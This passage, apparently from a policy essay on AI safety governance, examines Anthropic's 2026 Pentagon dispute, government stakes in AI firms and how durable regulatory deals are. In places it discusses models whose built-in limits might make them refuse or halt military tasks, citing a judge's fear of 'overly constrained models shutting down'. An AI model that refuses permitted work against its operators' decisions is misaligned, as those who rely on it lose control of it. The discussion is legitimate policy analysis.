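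Nvidia had signed the accord as a company, so Kress took over its promises along with the job. Any private understanding between Huang and Trump would have been worth much less to her. Likewise, the memoranda that Peter Kyle signed for the British government remained in place under his successor, Liz Kendall. Signing in the name of a company or department helps an agreement survive a change of personnel, but it does not force anyone to carry it out.

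Huang's return may also have made his relationship with Trump more personal, because he now partly owes his job to the president. Trump's administration enforces the export controls on Nvidia's chips, and congressional committees are investigating whether some of those chips were diverted to China. According to Orton, Trump announced that the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Trump also urged Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls. There is no public evidence that Huang promised anything in return for Trump's support.

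For safety, the most worrying part of the episode is that it suggests a president can influence a company's board. The accord relies on a committee of each company's board to restrain the chief executive. If a board changes its choice of chief executive soon after hearing from the White House, its committee may also hesitate to stop a release that the president wants. This was one personnel decision, and it may have been the right one for shareholders, but a committee that a president can influence is a weak check on a bargain between that president and the chief executive.

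### Don't laws change with elections too?

No policy is permanent, as defenders of deals can fairly point out. A new president can replace agency heads, and a new Congress can repeal laws. Deals differ from other policies in how many people have to agree to a change, how long it takes and whether the public gets any warning. The times below are rough estimates.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Main steps | Likely time |
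|---|---|---|---|
| Personal understanding | The leader or the executive | None, and the decision may stay private | Minutes |
| Executive order | The president | Sign and publish a new order | A day |
| Final regulation | The agency that made it | Publish a proposal, consider comments, give reasons, defend the decision in court | Usually one to three years |
| Federal law | Congress and the president | Pass a repeal in both chambers and get the president's signature, or override a veto with two-thirds majorities | Often years, if ever |

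A safety duty is harder to abolish when more people have to agree. Suppose that after an election the president, the House and the Senate each have a one in two chance of wanting to abolish the duty. The president can revoke an executive order alone, so a duty that rests on one has a one in two chance of disappearing. Repealing a law takes all three, so the chance falls to one in eight if they decide independently. In reality, one party often wins all three, which makes repeal more likely than that. But most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a determined minority, which makes repeal less likely.

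One shortcut is for Congress to cancel a recent regulation, which takes only simple majorities if the president agrees. An administration can also leave a regulation in place and stop enforcing it, as Trump's did with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last week to restrict exports of advanced AI chips. Trump's officials announced that they would rescind the rule. In the meantime, the under secretary in charge told his staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. Kharon reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the decision by saying the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. In September 2025, months later, a replacement was still only an item on the bureau's agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory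 Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

So the objection is partly right, because when only one agency can enforce a rule, a new president can make it ineffective almost as quickly as he can revoke an order. The Diffusion Rule was also easy to undo because export controls are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public.

A company that relies on such leniency still takes a risk. If the law remains in force, the next administration can often penalize past violations, and for many federal civil penalties it has five years from the violation to do so. A company with a ten-year plan may therefore comply with a law that the current president ignores, whereas a later official cannot enforce a personal understanding that has ended.

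Outdated safety laws are as hard to repeal as good ones. This is a reason to be careful about what goes into a law, but it doesn't make an understanding between two people any more reliable.

### After the midterm elections

The Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026, but Trump's term runs until January 2029. He can still veto bills, direct federal agencies and end or rewrite his own orders. The win therefore gives Democrats more power to investigate than to make decisions.

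A party that controls a chamber of Congress also controls its committees, which can subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath. Under the accord, auditors report only to the companies' own boards, but from January 2027 a committee could demand those reports. That would make companies more likely to be caught breaking a promise, although Trump would still decide whether the executive branch acted. After Huang's reinstatement, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, promised that his party would "wield their full power to investigate" any wrongdoing by the administration or Nvidia's executives. Congress can also investigate without a change of majority, since three House committees had already arranged to interview Huang.

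New legislation will be harder. Without Trump's support, a safety law would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers. Democrats could try to attach safety terms to a spending or defence bill that Trump wants to sign. This would also be a bargain, but its terms would be written into law.

The election also gives companies a reason to look beyond Trump, whose ability to reward or punish them will shrink as January 2029 approaches. A close relationship with him could even become a liability, since a successor could use the same discretion over licences, contracts and investigations against Trump's allies. Companies that expect the next president to care about safety may keep their promises under the accord to have a good record to show, while those that expect an indifferent president can start doing less to keep them before Trump leaves.

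## What happens to a company whose safety limits the government rejects?

A company can lose a government's favour by keeping a safety commitment. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement. The government stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to cut off much of its other business. Courts blocked most of these measures, but by the autumn the department was replacing Claude with competitors' models.

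### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out the two disputed uses. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. The Pentagon did not seem worried about the limits at first, since it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

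In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree.

If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second that they cannot do without it.

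Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He argued that fully autonomous weapons needed guardrails that did not yet exist, and the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable. The company worried that AI lets a government watch people in ways existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would not rule out much surveillance. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

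### Who should decide?

The government's position rests on a sound principle. Unlike Amodei, the people who command the armed forces are chosen by voters, and Congress and the courts limit what those forces may do. Officers also need to know that their tools will work during an operation, even if the supplier objects to it.

The Pentagon had some grounds for concern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic gave the court press reports that linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief of research and technology, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and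 Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to the operation. Michael also recalled a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said officials could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. If he remembered correctly, that arrangement would have worked poorly in wartime.

Anthropic's principle is sound too. Suppliers may normally refuse to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe, and developers know better than their customers how their models fail. This argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, where the company's objection was close to an engineer's warning. It is weaker for surveillance, because voters and Congress should decide how far the state may watch its citizens. Still, one company's refusal to help with surveillance does not prevent Congress from allowing it or other companies from supplying it.

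The two principles therefore conflict less than they seemed to in the argument between Hegseth and Amodei. A government can choose its tools and a company can choose what it sells, as long as each is free to walk away. The conflict would be real if every capable supplier refused the same use, because a few executives would then be setting military policy. That was not the situation in February, when Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised its concerns.

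### A lost contract and a blacklist

On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in March that, under that rule, a company that used Claude for its customer-service chatbot could not have remained a defence contractor. Within a week, the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government had never applied that label to an American company.

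| Measure | What it reached | Basis | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon stops buying Claude | Anthropic's military sales | Ordinary purchasing powers | Nobody disputes the right to do this |
| Ban on use by all federal agencies | Civilian work as well | Trump's instruction on social media | Blocked as retaliation |
| Ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Private business unrelated to the military | None, as the government conceded | Struck down |
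| Designation under section 3252 | Supplies for national security systems | Law on sabotage by an "adversary" | Struck down |
| Designation under a 2018 law | Claude in Pentagon information systems, including through contractors | Broader law on supply-chain security | Upheld by two votes to one, with a request for rehearing |

The first measure is an ordinary refusal to buy. Anthropic would have lost its military work, including an award worth up to $200 million. The second and third punished the company in markets where its limits made no difference. In one of the California court's examples, Trump's ban would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, which has nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons.

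More than a hundred businesses quickly contacted Anthropic, many of them afraid of what might happen if they kept working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It had reason to estimate high because it was suing the government, but the government's lawyers gave no figure of their own. They pointed instead to Anthropic's growth in the spring, when a court had already suspended most of the measures.

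### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. It filed a second lawsuit the same day in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to that court. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban and the first designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

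Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may secretly subvert a military system. In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found that openly insisting on contract terms did not pose that risk. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that a model does not change once the military has installed it, that Anthropic cannot access it there, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers then dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

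Lin also concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism. Michael's own memorandum supported her conclusion, because he had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

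Anthropic lost its other case, in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of a court managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation.

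The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Katsas found no retaliation because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

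Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she took that verb to mean deliberate deception, which does not describe a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts applied different laws, so both could have ruled correctly on the designations. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its clearance, which supports Katsas's view. Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's. The government probably had both motives.

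The D.C. Circuit's account is in one way more worrying for other companies. A company can avoid retaliation for its speech by keeping quiet, but on Katsas's reading, a company that politely and privately refused a contract term could still be officially labeled a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request in a brief (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed three major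 pro-executive rulings since 2018. Until it does, the second designation stands, and the appeals in both cases could take years.

### What the competitors accepted

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August to its internal AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By 11 September, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

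Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so these competitors have very probably accepted it. They may still have limits. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and it reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, having just lost the work to OpenAI, and Anthropic later published his apology for the memo.

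If the safety layer works, it may restrain the military more than Anthropic's terms did, because it can make a model refuse an order, while Anthropic's terms relied on the military to keep a promise. Such a refusal is closer to what Katsas feared than anything in Anthropic's contract. The Pentagon may have objected less to limits in general than to a supplier that put them in writing and defended them in public.

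### Yukos and Ant Group

Other governments have gone much further against prominent firms. In October 2003, Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man and the head of Yukos, one of its largest oil companies. He had funded opposition parties, lobbied against higher oil taxes and, at a televised meeting, challenged President Vladimir Putin about corruption.

The Russian state mainly used tax law against Yukos. It demanded more than $20 billion in back taxes and penalties, then auctioned the company's largest production unit to an unknown bidder in December 2004. The state oil company Rosneft bought the bidder within days, and Yukos went bankrupt in 2006. Yukos had avoided taxes through shell companies in low-tax regions, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2011 that Russia had grounds to pursue it. But the court also found some of the penalties unlawful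 and the rushed collection disproportionate.

After seeing what happened to Yukos, most other business leaders stopped funding the opposition. Roman Abramovich sold his oil company Sibneft, which had been merging with Yukos, to state-controlled Gazprom in 2005. An arbitration tribunal awarded Yukos's main shareholders about $50 billion in 2014, ten years after the company had lost its best oil fields. The award came too late to save the company, and the shareholders have struggled to collect it.

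Ant Group, the Chinese payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, was about to raise some $34 billion in what would have been the world's largest stock market listing. On 24 October 2020, Ma gave a speech accusing regulators of stifling innovation and banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start.

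In this case the government used financial regulation, which also had a real purpose. Ant kept only about 2 per cent of the loans it arranged on its own books, so banks carried nearly all the risk. New draft rules would have required such lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of the loans they made jointly with banks. But regulators had known about Ant's lending when they approved the listing, and the speech probably explains why they acted when they did. Ma later gave up control of the company. The campaign spread to other technology firms, and in 2021 Tencent and Alibaba each pledged 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) to social programmes that the government favoured.

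In all three countries, officials used laws with legitimate purposes against a firm whose leader had recently defied or criticized them in public. A law's purpose is therefore poor evidence of why the government used it in a particular case. The timing of the action and the government's treatment of similar firms are better evidence.

The cases differ most in how soon anyone could stop the government. Anthropic won a court order within a month, before most of the damage was done. Ma had no realistic way to challenge the suspension, and the Yukos shareholders won only after the assets were gone. Amodei also remained free to run his company and criticize the government, unlike Khodorkovsky, who spent ten years in prison.

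### Advertising in Hungary

A government can also reward and punish firms by choosing where to spend its money. In Hungary, ministries and state-owned companies buy a good deal of advertising. In *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) studied whether media outlets with ties to the governing party received more of it, and whether they gave the government gentler coverage in return.

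To rule out the possibility that connected outlets simply had the audiences advertisers wanted, Szeidl and Szucs looked at moments when an outlet changed hands or its owner changed sides, since readers do not change overnight. The best-known break came in February 2015, when the businessman Lajos Simicska fell out with his old friend, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. State advertising moved away from Simicska's outlets, which began to report more on government corruption. In April 2018, days after Orbán won another term, Simicska announced that he would close his main newspaper, *Magyar Nemzet*.

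An owner's opinions could explain the change in coverage without any exchange of favours. Szeidl and Szucs used a model to separate the two explanations and estimated that both mattered. Their estimates also suggest that selective advertising changes who owns the media, because an outlet is worth more to an investor whom the government likes.

The Hungarian study makes it harder to separate refusing to buy from punishing. Orbán's government did not need to ban anyone from dealing with Simicska, because a large customer can do great harm just by no longer buying. We should therefore also ask whether a government is choosing a product or rewarding loyalty. An advertisement reaches the same readers whatever the newspaper's owner thinks of the prime minister, so the owner's views are not a practical reason to withdraw it. The Pentagon, by contrast, had a practical reason to reject a model it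 could not use as it wished. The civilian agencies that dropped Claude had no such reason, and Trump gave them a political one when he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in his announcement.

### Did the limits survive?

Anthropic kept both limits, but they now apply to little of the Pentagon's use of AI, so most of the protection they were supposed to give is gone. If the move away from Claude went to plan, the military's classified work now runs on models from companies that did not insist on those limits. Anthropic can still say that its own model is not being used for either prohibited purpose, and the public learned from the dispute that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limits on these uses beyond the law.

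Anthropic had criticized the Trump administration's policies and Trump attacked the company by name, so its relationship with the president did not protect it. The courts did more than anything else to make it possible for Anthropic to keep its limits. Without the March injunction, every defence contractor would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But the courts could not make the military accept the limits, and the military never had to because OpenAI, Google and xAI were competing with Anthropic.

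The government's need for Anthropic's technology helped to repair relations. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed the new Mythos model with Amodei. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began to use it. On 29 September, four days after the defeat in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic signed the White House accord. The Pentagon still did not drop its demand. Michael, who wrote the case against the company, now also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he deals with Anthropic in two roles. Andrew Ferguson also deals with the company in two roles, one of them through the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry.

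Retaliation makes a safety commitment far more expensive to keep. Suppose a company's limits cost it a $200 million contract, and retaliation would cost it another $3 billion unless a court intervenes. If the company sees a two-in-three chance that a court will intervene, its expected loss from keeping the limits is $1.2 billion, six times the value of the contract. The $3 billion is invented but in line with Anthropic's estimate of several billion. Unlike in the earlier compliance model, where breaking a promise put a firm's relationship with a leader at risk, the firm here risks that relationship and much else by keeping its promise.

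Winning in court does not undo all the damage either. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic could absorb such losses because it had other customers, good lawyers and a model that the government wanted. A small developer that depended on defence contracts might give up its safety limits as soon as the government threatened it, and outsiders might never learn that the limits had existed.

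## Does it matter if the government becomes a shareholder?

A government that owns shares in an AI company loses money if it delays that company's next model and the shares fall. In 2026, Trump and OpenAI each promoted giving the public a stake in AI companies, which would make the government part-owner of firms whose models it reviews. Research on power plants, hospitals and water utilities suggests that regulators are somewhat more lenient when the owner is a government, but owning such a facility is only partly comparable to holding a small stake in an AI company. The effect of a stake depends largely on who holds the shares and what rights come with them.

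### A gift of 5 per cent

OpenAI began pitching a government stake to the White House in 2025. In April 2026 the company published a plan for a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and pay the returns to Americans. On 5 June, Trump confirmed that his administration was considering the idea. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, quotes him as saying that "pieces could be given to the American public". Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026) quotes him as saying that if people benefited from AI's success, "they're gonna like it better".

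On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Deutscher (2026) calculated in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that this stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give a similar share. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were at a very early stage and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

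At the time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Tom's Hardware noted that the offer became public days after the government had delayed GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been promoting the idea for a year, so the delay cannot have inspired it, but the delay gave the company another reason to pursue it. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

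A source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic was instead exploring a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans out of taxes on the AI sector (Reuters, *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, 2026). Executives at Microsoft and Meta had already reacted coldly to the idea of giving up shares, as Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*.

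The largest proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would make certain AI companies transfer half of their equity to a public fund, which would get voting rights and board seats. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional. It also notes that the White House had released no details of its own plan as of July.

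The September accord covers audits rather than shares, but the administration has kept seeking ownership elsewhere. TAG24's *Howard Lutnick reportedly pushed startup company to give US control* (2026) described in November how the commerce secretary had pressed a battery company for a majority stake in return for federal funding. Democrats may not undo such deals. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reported that progressives were considering how to use the government's stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election. A stake can therefore outlast the president who acquired it, but his successor may want something different from the company.

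### Intel, US Steel and Nvidia

The administration had already made several deals that gave it a share of a company's money, or a say in its decisions.

| Deal | What the government receives | Its say over the company | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, August 2025 | 9.9% of the shares, for $8.9 billion | No board seat, and it votes with the board on most matters | Subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip-making |
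| US Steel, June 2025 | A "golden share" with no claim on profits | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions | Condition for approving a Japanese takeover |
| Nvidia's H20 chip, August 2025 | 15% of revenue from sales to China | None | No published rule |
| Nvidia's H200 chip, announced December 2025 | 25% of the value of chips sold to China | None | Import tariff and licensing rule of January 2026 |

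The Intel deal came two weeks after Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Intel was already due to receive most of the money as grants. In exchange for the shares, the government paid sooner and gave up many of the grant conditions that it could have enforced, including construction milestones. The investment has done very well. By July 2026, Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent, Axios reported, although other chip stocks had also risen.

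Nvidia needed a licence to sell Chinese customers the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent of the revenue and Jensen Huang had negotiated him down to 15. The smaller chipmaker AMD accepted the same terms. The deal's legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. It raised little money, since Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

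The administration found a way around the export problem for the more powerful H200. The January rule requires the chips, which are made in Taiwan, to be tested in the United States before they go to China. The government can therefore charge a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States. This arrangement is closer to a rule than the H20 deal was, because its terms are public and cover comparable chips from other companies.

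Sharing revenue creates a more direct conflict of interest than owning shares. The government collects $250 million if it approves $1 billion of H200 sales, and nothing if it refuses them on security grounds. The payment doesn't make the chips any less useful to the Chinese military.

### What would a delay cost the government?

Suppose the government owns 5 per cent of a company worth $852 billion, and its safety officials want three more months to test a new model. The delay would lower the company's value by 2 per cent, or about $17 billion, so the government's shares would lose about $850 million. Suppose also that the extra tests would reduce the chance of an accident costing the public $50 billion by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $500 million. (The 2 per cent, the accident and its probability are invented.)

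An official who weighed only public safety would order the tests, but one who also counted the loss on the government's shares would release the model, because $850 million is more than $500 million. The model would be equally dangerous either way. Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reuters he worried that a government with a stake would focus more on making its investment pay off than on protecting the public interest.

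But the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes profits at 21 per cent. If a delay costs shareholders $17 billion after tax, the government could also lose about $4.5 billion in federal tax, over five times the $850 million it would lose on its shares. Advocates of a stake could reasonably ask why the extra $850 million would corrupt officials if the $4.5 billion doesn't already.

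One answer is that a stake in a single company gives the government a reason to care which company wins. Customers who leave a delayed company often go to an American competitor, which then pays tax on the profits, but the government's stake gains nothing from those sales. Losses on shares are also more visible, because a president can watch the price fall on the day of a decision, whereas lost tax revenue may not appear for years, particularly from AI companies that don't yet make a profit.

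Equal stakes in every leading company would remove much of the government's reason to favour one of them, making enforcement fairer. But the government would still have a conflict of interest over rules that slow down the whole industry, and might become more reluctant to regulate any of the companies. At July's valuations, 5 per cent of OpenAI and 5 per cent of Anthropic were together worth about $91 billion, so a safety rule that lowered both companies' value by 2 per cent would reduce the value of the government's stakes by about $1.8 billion.

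### When governments regulate governments

Nobody has yet measured how a minority federal stake affects the safety of an AI company. The closest large study, *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016), compared US power plants, hospitals and water utilities that governments own outright with private ones that have to obey the same environmental laws.

They expected public facilities to break the law more often. A private company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. They also expected regulators to be more lenient with public facilities, because the public that the regulator serves would have to pay any fine, and public agencies have political allies who can help them appeal. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, fought environmental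 laws that blocked its Tellico Dam. It lost in court, but Congress then exempted the dam.

The air-quality data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. The drinking-water data cover 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for differences such as facility size, past violations and the income of the surrounding county.

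| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violation of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
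| Fine for an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The results on violations are fairly convincing, although the differences for air are only about one percentage point a year. The largest gap is in testing and reporting, which depend more on management than on the quality of the local river. AI companies' promises are also largely about testing and reporting. But when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant. They suggest this is because the wider group mixes very different facilities.

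The evidence on penalties is weaker because only the result on fines is significant. But it resembles the findings on politically connected private firms, which American regulators investigated as often as other firms but punished more lightly.

Most of the public power plants and water utilities in the study belong to local governments. A town that owns its waterworks has to find the money for repairs, and regulators can hardly close the only water supply. An AI company that is 5 per cent owned by the federal government can still raise money from investors, and its other owners would pay 95 per cent of any fine. So there is little reason to expect a small stake to make the company itself careless in the way that public utilities seem to be.

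A federal regulator could be in a worse position with an AI company the government partly owns than with a town's waterworks. Fining the waterworks doesn't lower the value of federal property, but fining the company could make the government's shares worth less. The president would supervise both the officials who manage the shares and those who decide on the penalty.

General Motors is a closer match, because the federal government owned about 60 per cent of the company after its 2009 bankruptcy and also regulated the safety of its cars. The government sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, the company began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, which could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Critics asked whether regulators had ignored the defect to protect the government's investment, according to Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government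 Ownership Hindered Response* (2014).

The timing gives only limited support to the suspicion that government ownership influenced the safety agency. General Motors had known of problems with some switches since 2001, the Congressional Research Service (2014) noted, and the agency had declined to open an investigation in 2007, before the bailout. It declined again in 2010, when the government was the main owner. The agency may have misread the evidence both times, but because the government held the shares, nobody could easily rule out that ownership influenced the second decision.

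### The case for public ownership

Sanders argues that Americans should be able to "stop what's bad" as well as share in the profits. A shareholder with a seat on the board can learn things that regulators might not. A public director on the board committee that receives the accord's audits would see the findings and could object to a release before it happened. Public ownership also has precedents outside the bailouts, such as Alaska's permanent fund, which receives oil revenue and pays residents a dividend every year.

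Sharing the wealth is a reasonable aim, but it does not make a model safer. A stake helps safety only if it gives the government information or the power to act on it. The Intel deal gives it neither, since the government has no board seat and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. If a stake in OpenAI followed the same terms, the government would have a financial reason to be lenient and no more information about the company's safety tests.

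The US Steel deal has the opposite design. The golden share pays no dividend, so the government gains no money by letting the company do as it likes, but it can still block certain decisions. A similar share in an AI company could let the government stop the release of a dangerous model, but only if whoever held the veto used it well. US Steel's charter gives that power to Donald Trump by name for as long as he is president. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened to use the veto. The aim in that case was to protect jobs, and a president could also use a veto over AI models for purposes other than safety.

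### Who should hold the shares?

In June, Trump's advisers disagreed about where any AI shares should go. Mueller reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The choice would affect safety as well as who gets the money.

Lutnick's department licenses exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Trump had also put Lutnick in charge of the export controls on Anthropic's models. If the department also managed the shares, as it does with Intel's, one official could oversee the tests, decide on a licence and be responsible for the investment.

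Giving the shares to households would leave each person with only a small conflict of interest. Divided among all Americans, 5 per cent of OpenAI comes to about $125 each, and the delay in the example would cost each person $2.50. Few people would vote against a safety rule over that. The amounts under Sanders's plan would be large enough to matter. His office estimated that the fund could pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Millions of voters would then have a reason to defend AI companies' profits, much as Mexico's regional bosses defended the banks that paid them. Sanders's fund could also use its shareholder votes to slow the companies down, but only if its managers were willing to cut the dividend.

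A fund can separate the shares from the regulators if its managers have fixed terms, cannot discuss the companies with safety officials and hold equal stakes in all of them. Moving the shares to a department other than the regulator is not enough when the president can dismiss the heads of both. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Taxpayers Now Appear Likely to Recover Billions More Than First Expected* (2011) found that conflicting goals had weakened accountability in the car bailouts, even though the Treasury held the shares and a different department regulated the cars.

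Of these features, separation from the regulator matters most, because a stake endangers safety mainly by influencing the people who decide on tests, releases and penalties. If those people gain nothing from a higher share price and answer to nobody who does, even a large public stake may do little harm. Without that separation, voting rights would let the government learn more about the risks, but it would still have a reason to accept them. A donated stake would probably need Congress's approval, so legislators could insist on these terms before the government received any shares.

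## What would make a safety commitment outlast the deal?

A safety commitment is more likely to outlast a deal if someone outside the deal can enforce it. For American AI companies, those enforcers are now mostly state attorneys general and the European Commission. Earlier negotiated promises by car makers and Dutch manufacturers show what can hold a company to its word and how another government can undo the arrangement.

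### Clean cars by contract

Federal law stops every American state except California from setting its own emission standards for new vehicles. California may set stricter standards if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver, and other states may then copy them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) counted more than 100 waivers in 58 years. Only the first Trump administration revoked one, in September 2019.

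That administration was also preparing to weaken the federal standards. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed on a compromise with the state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board, which announced it in *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*. Volvo joined them, and by August 2020 each company had signed its own contract.

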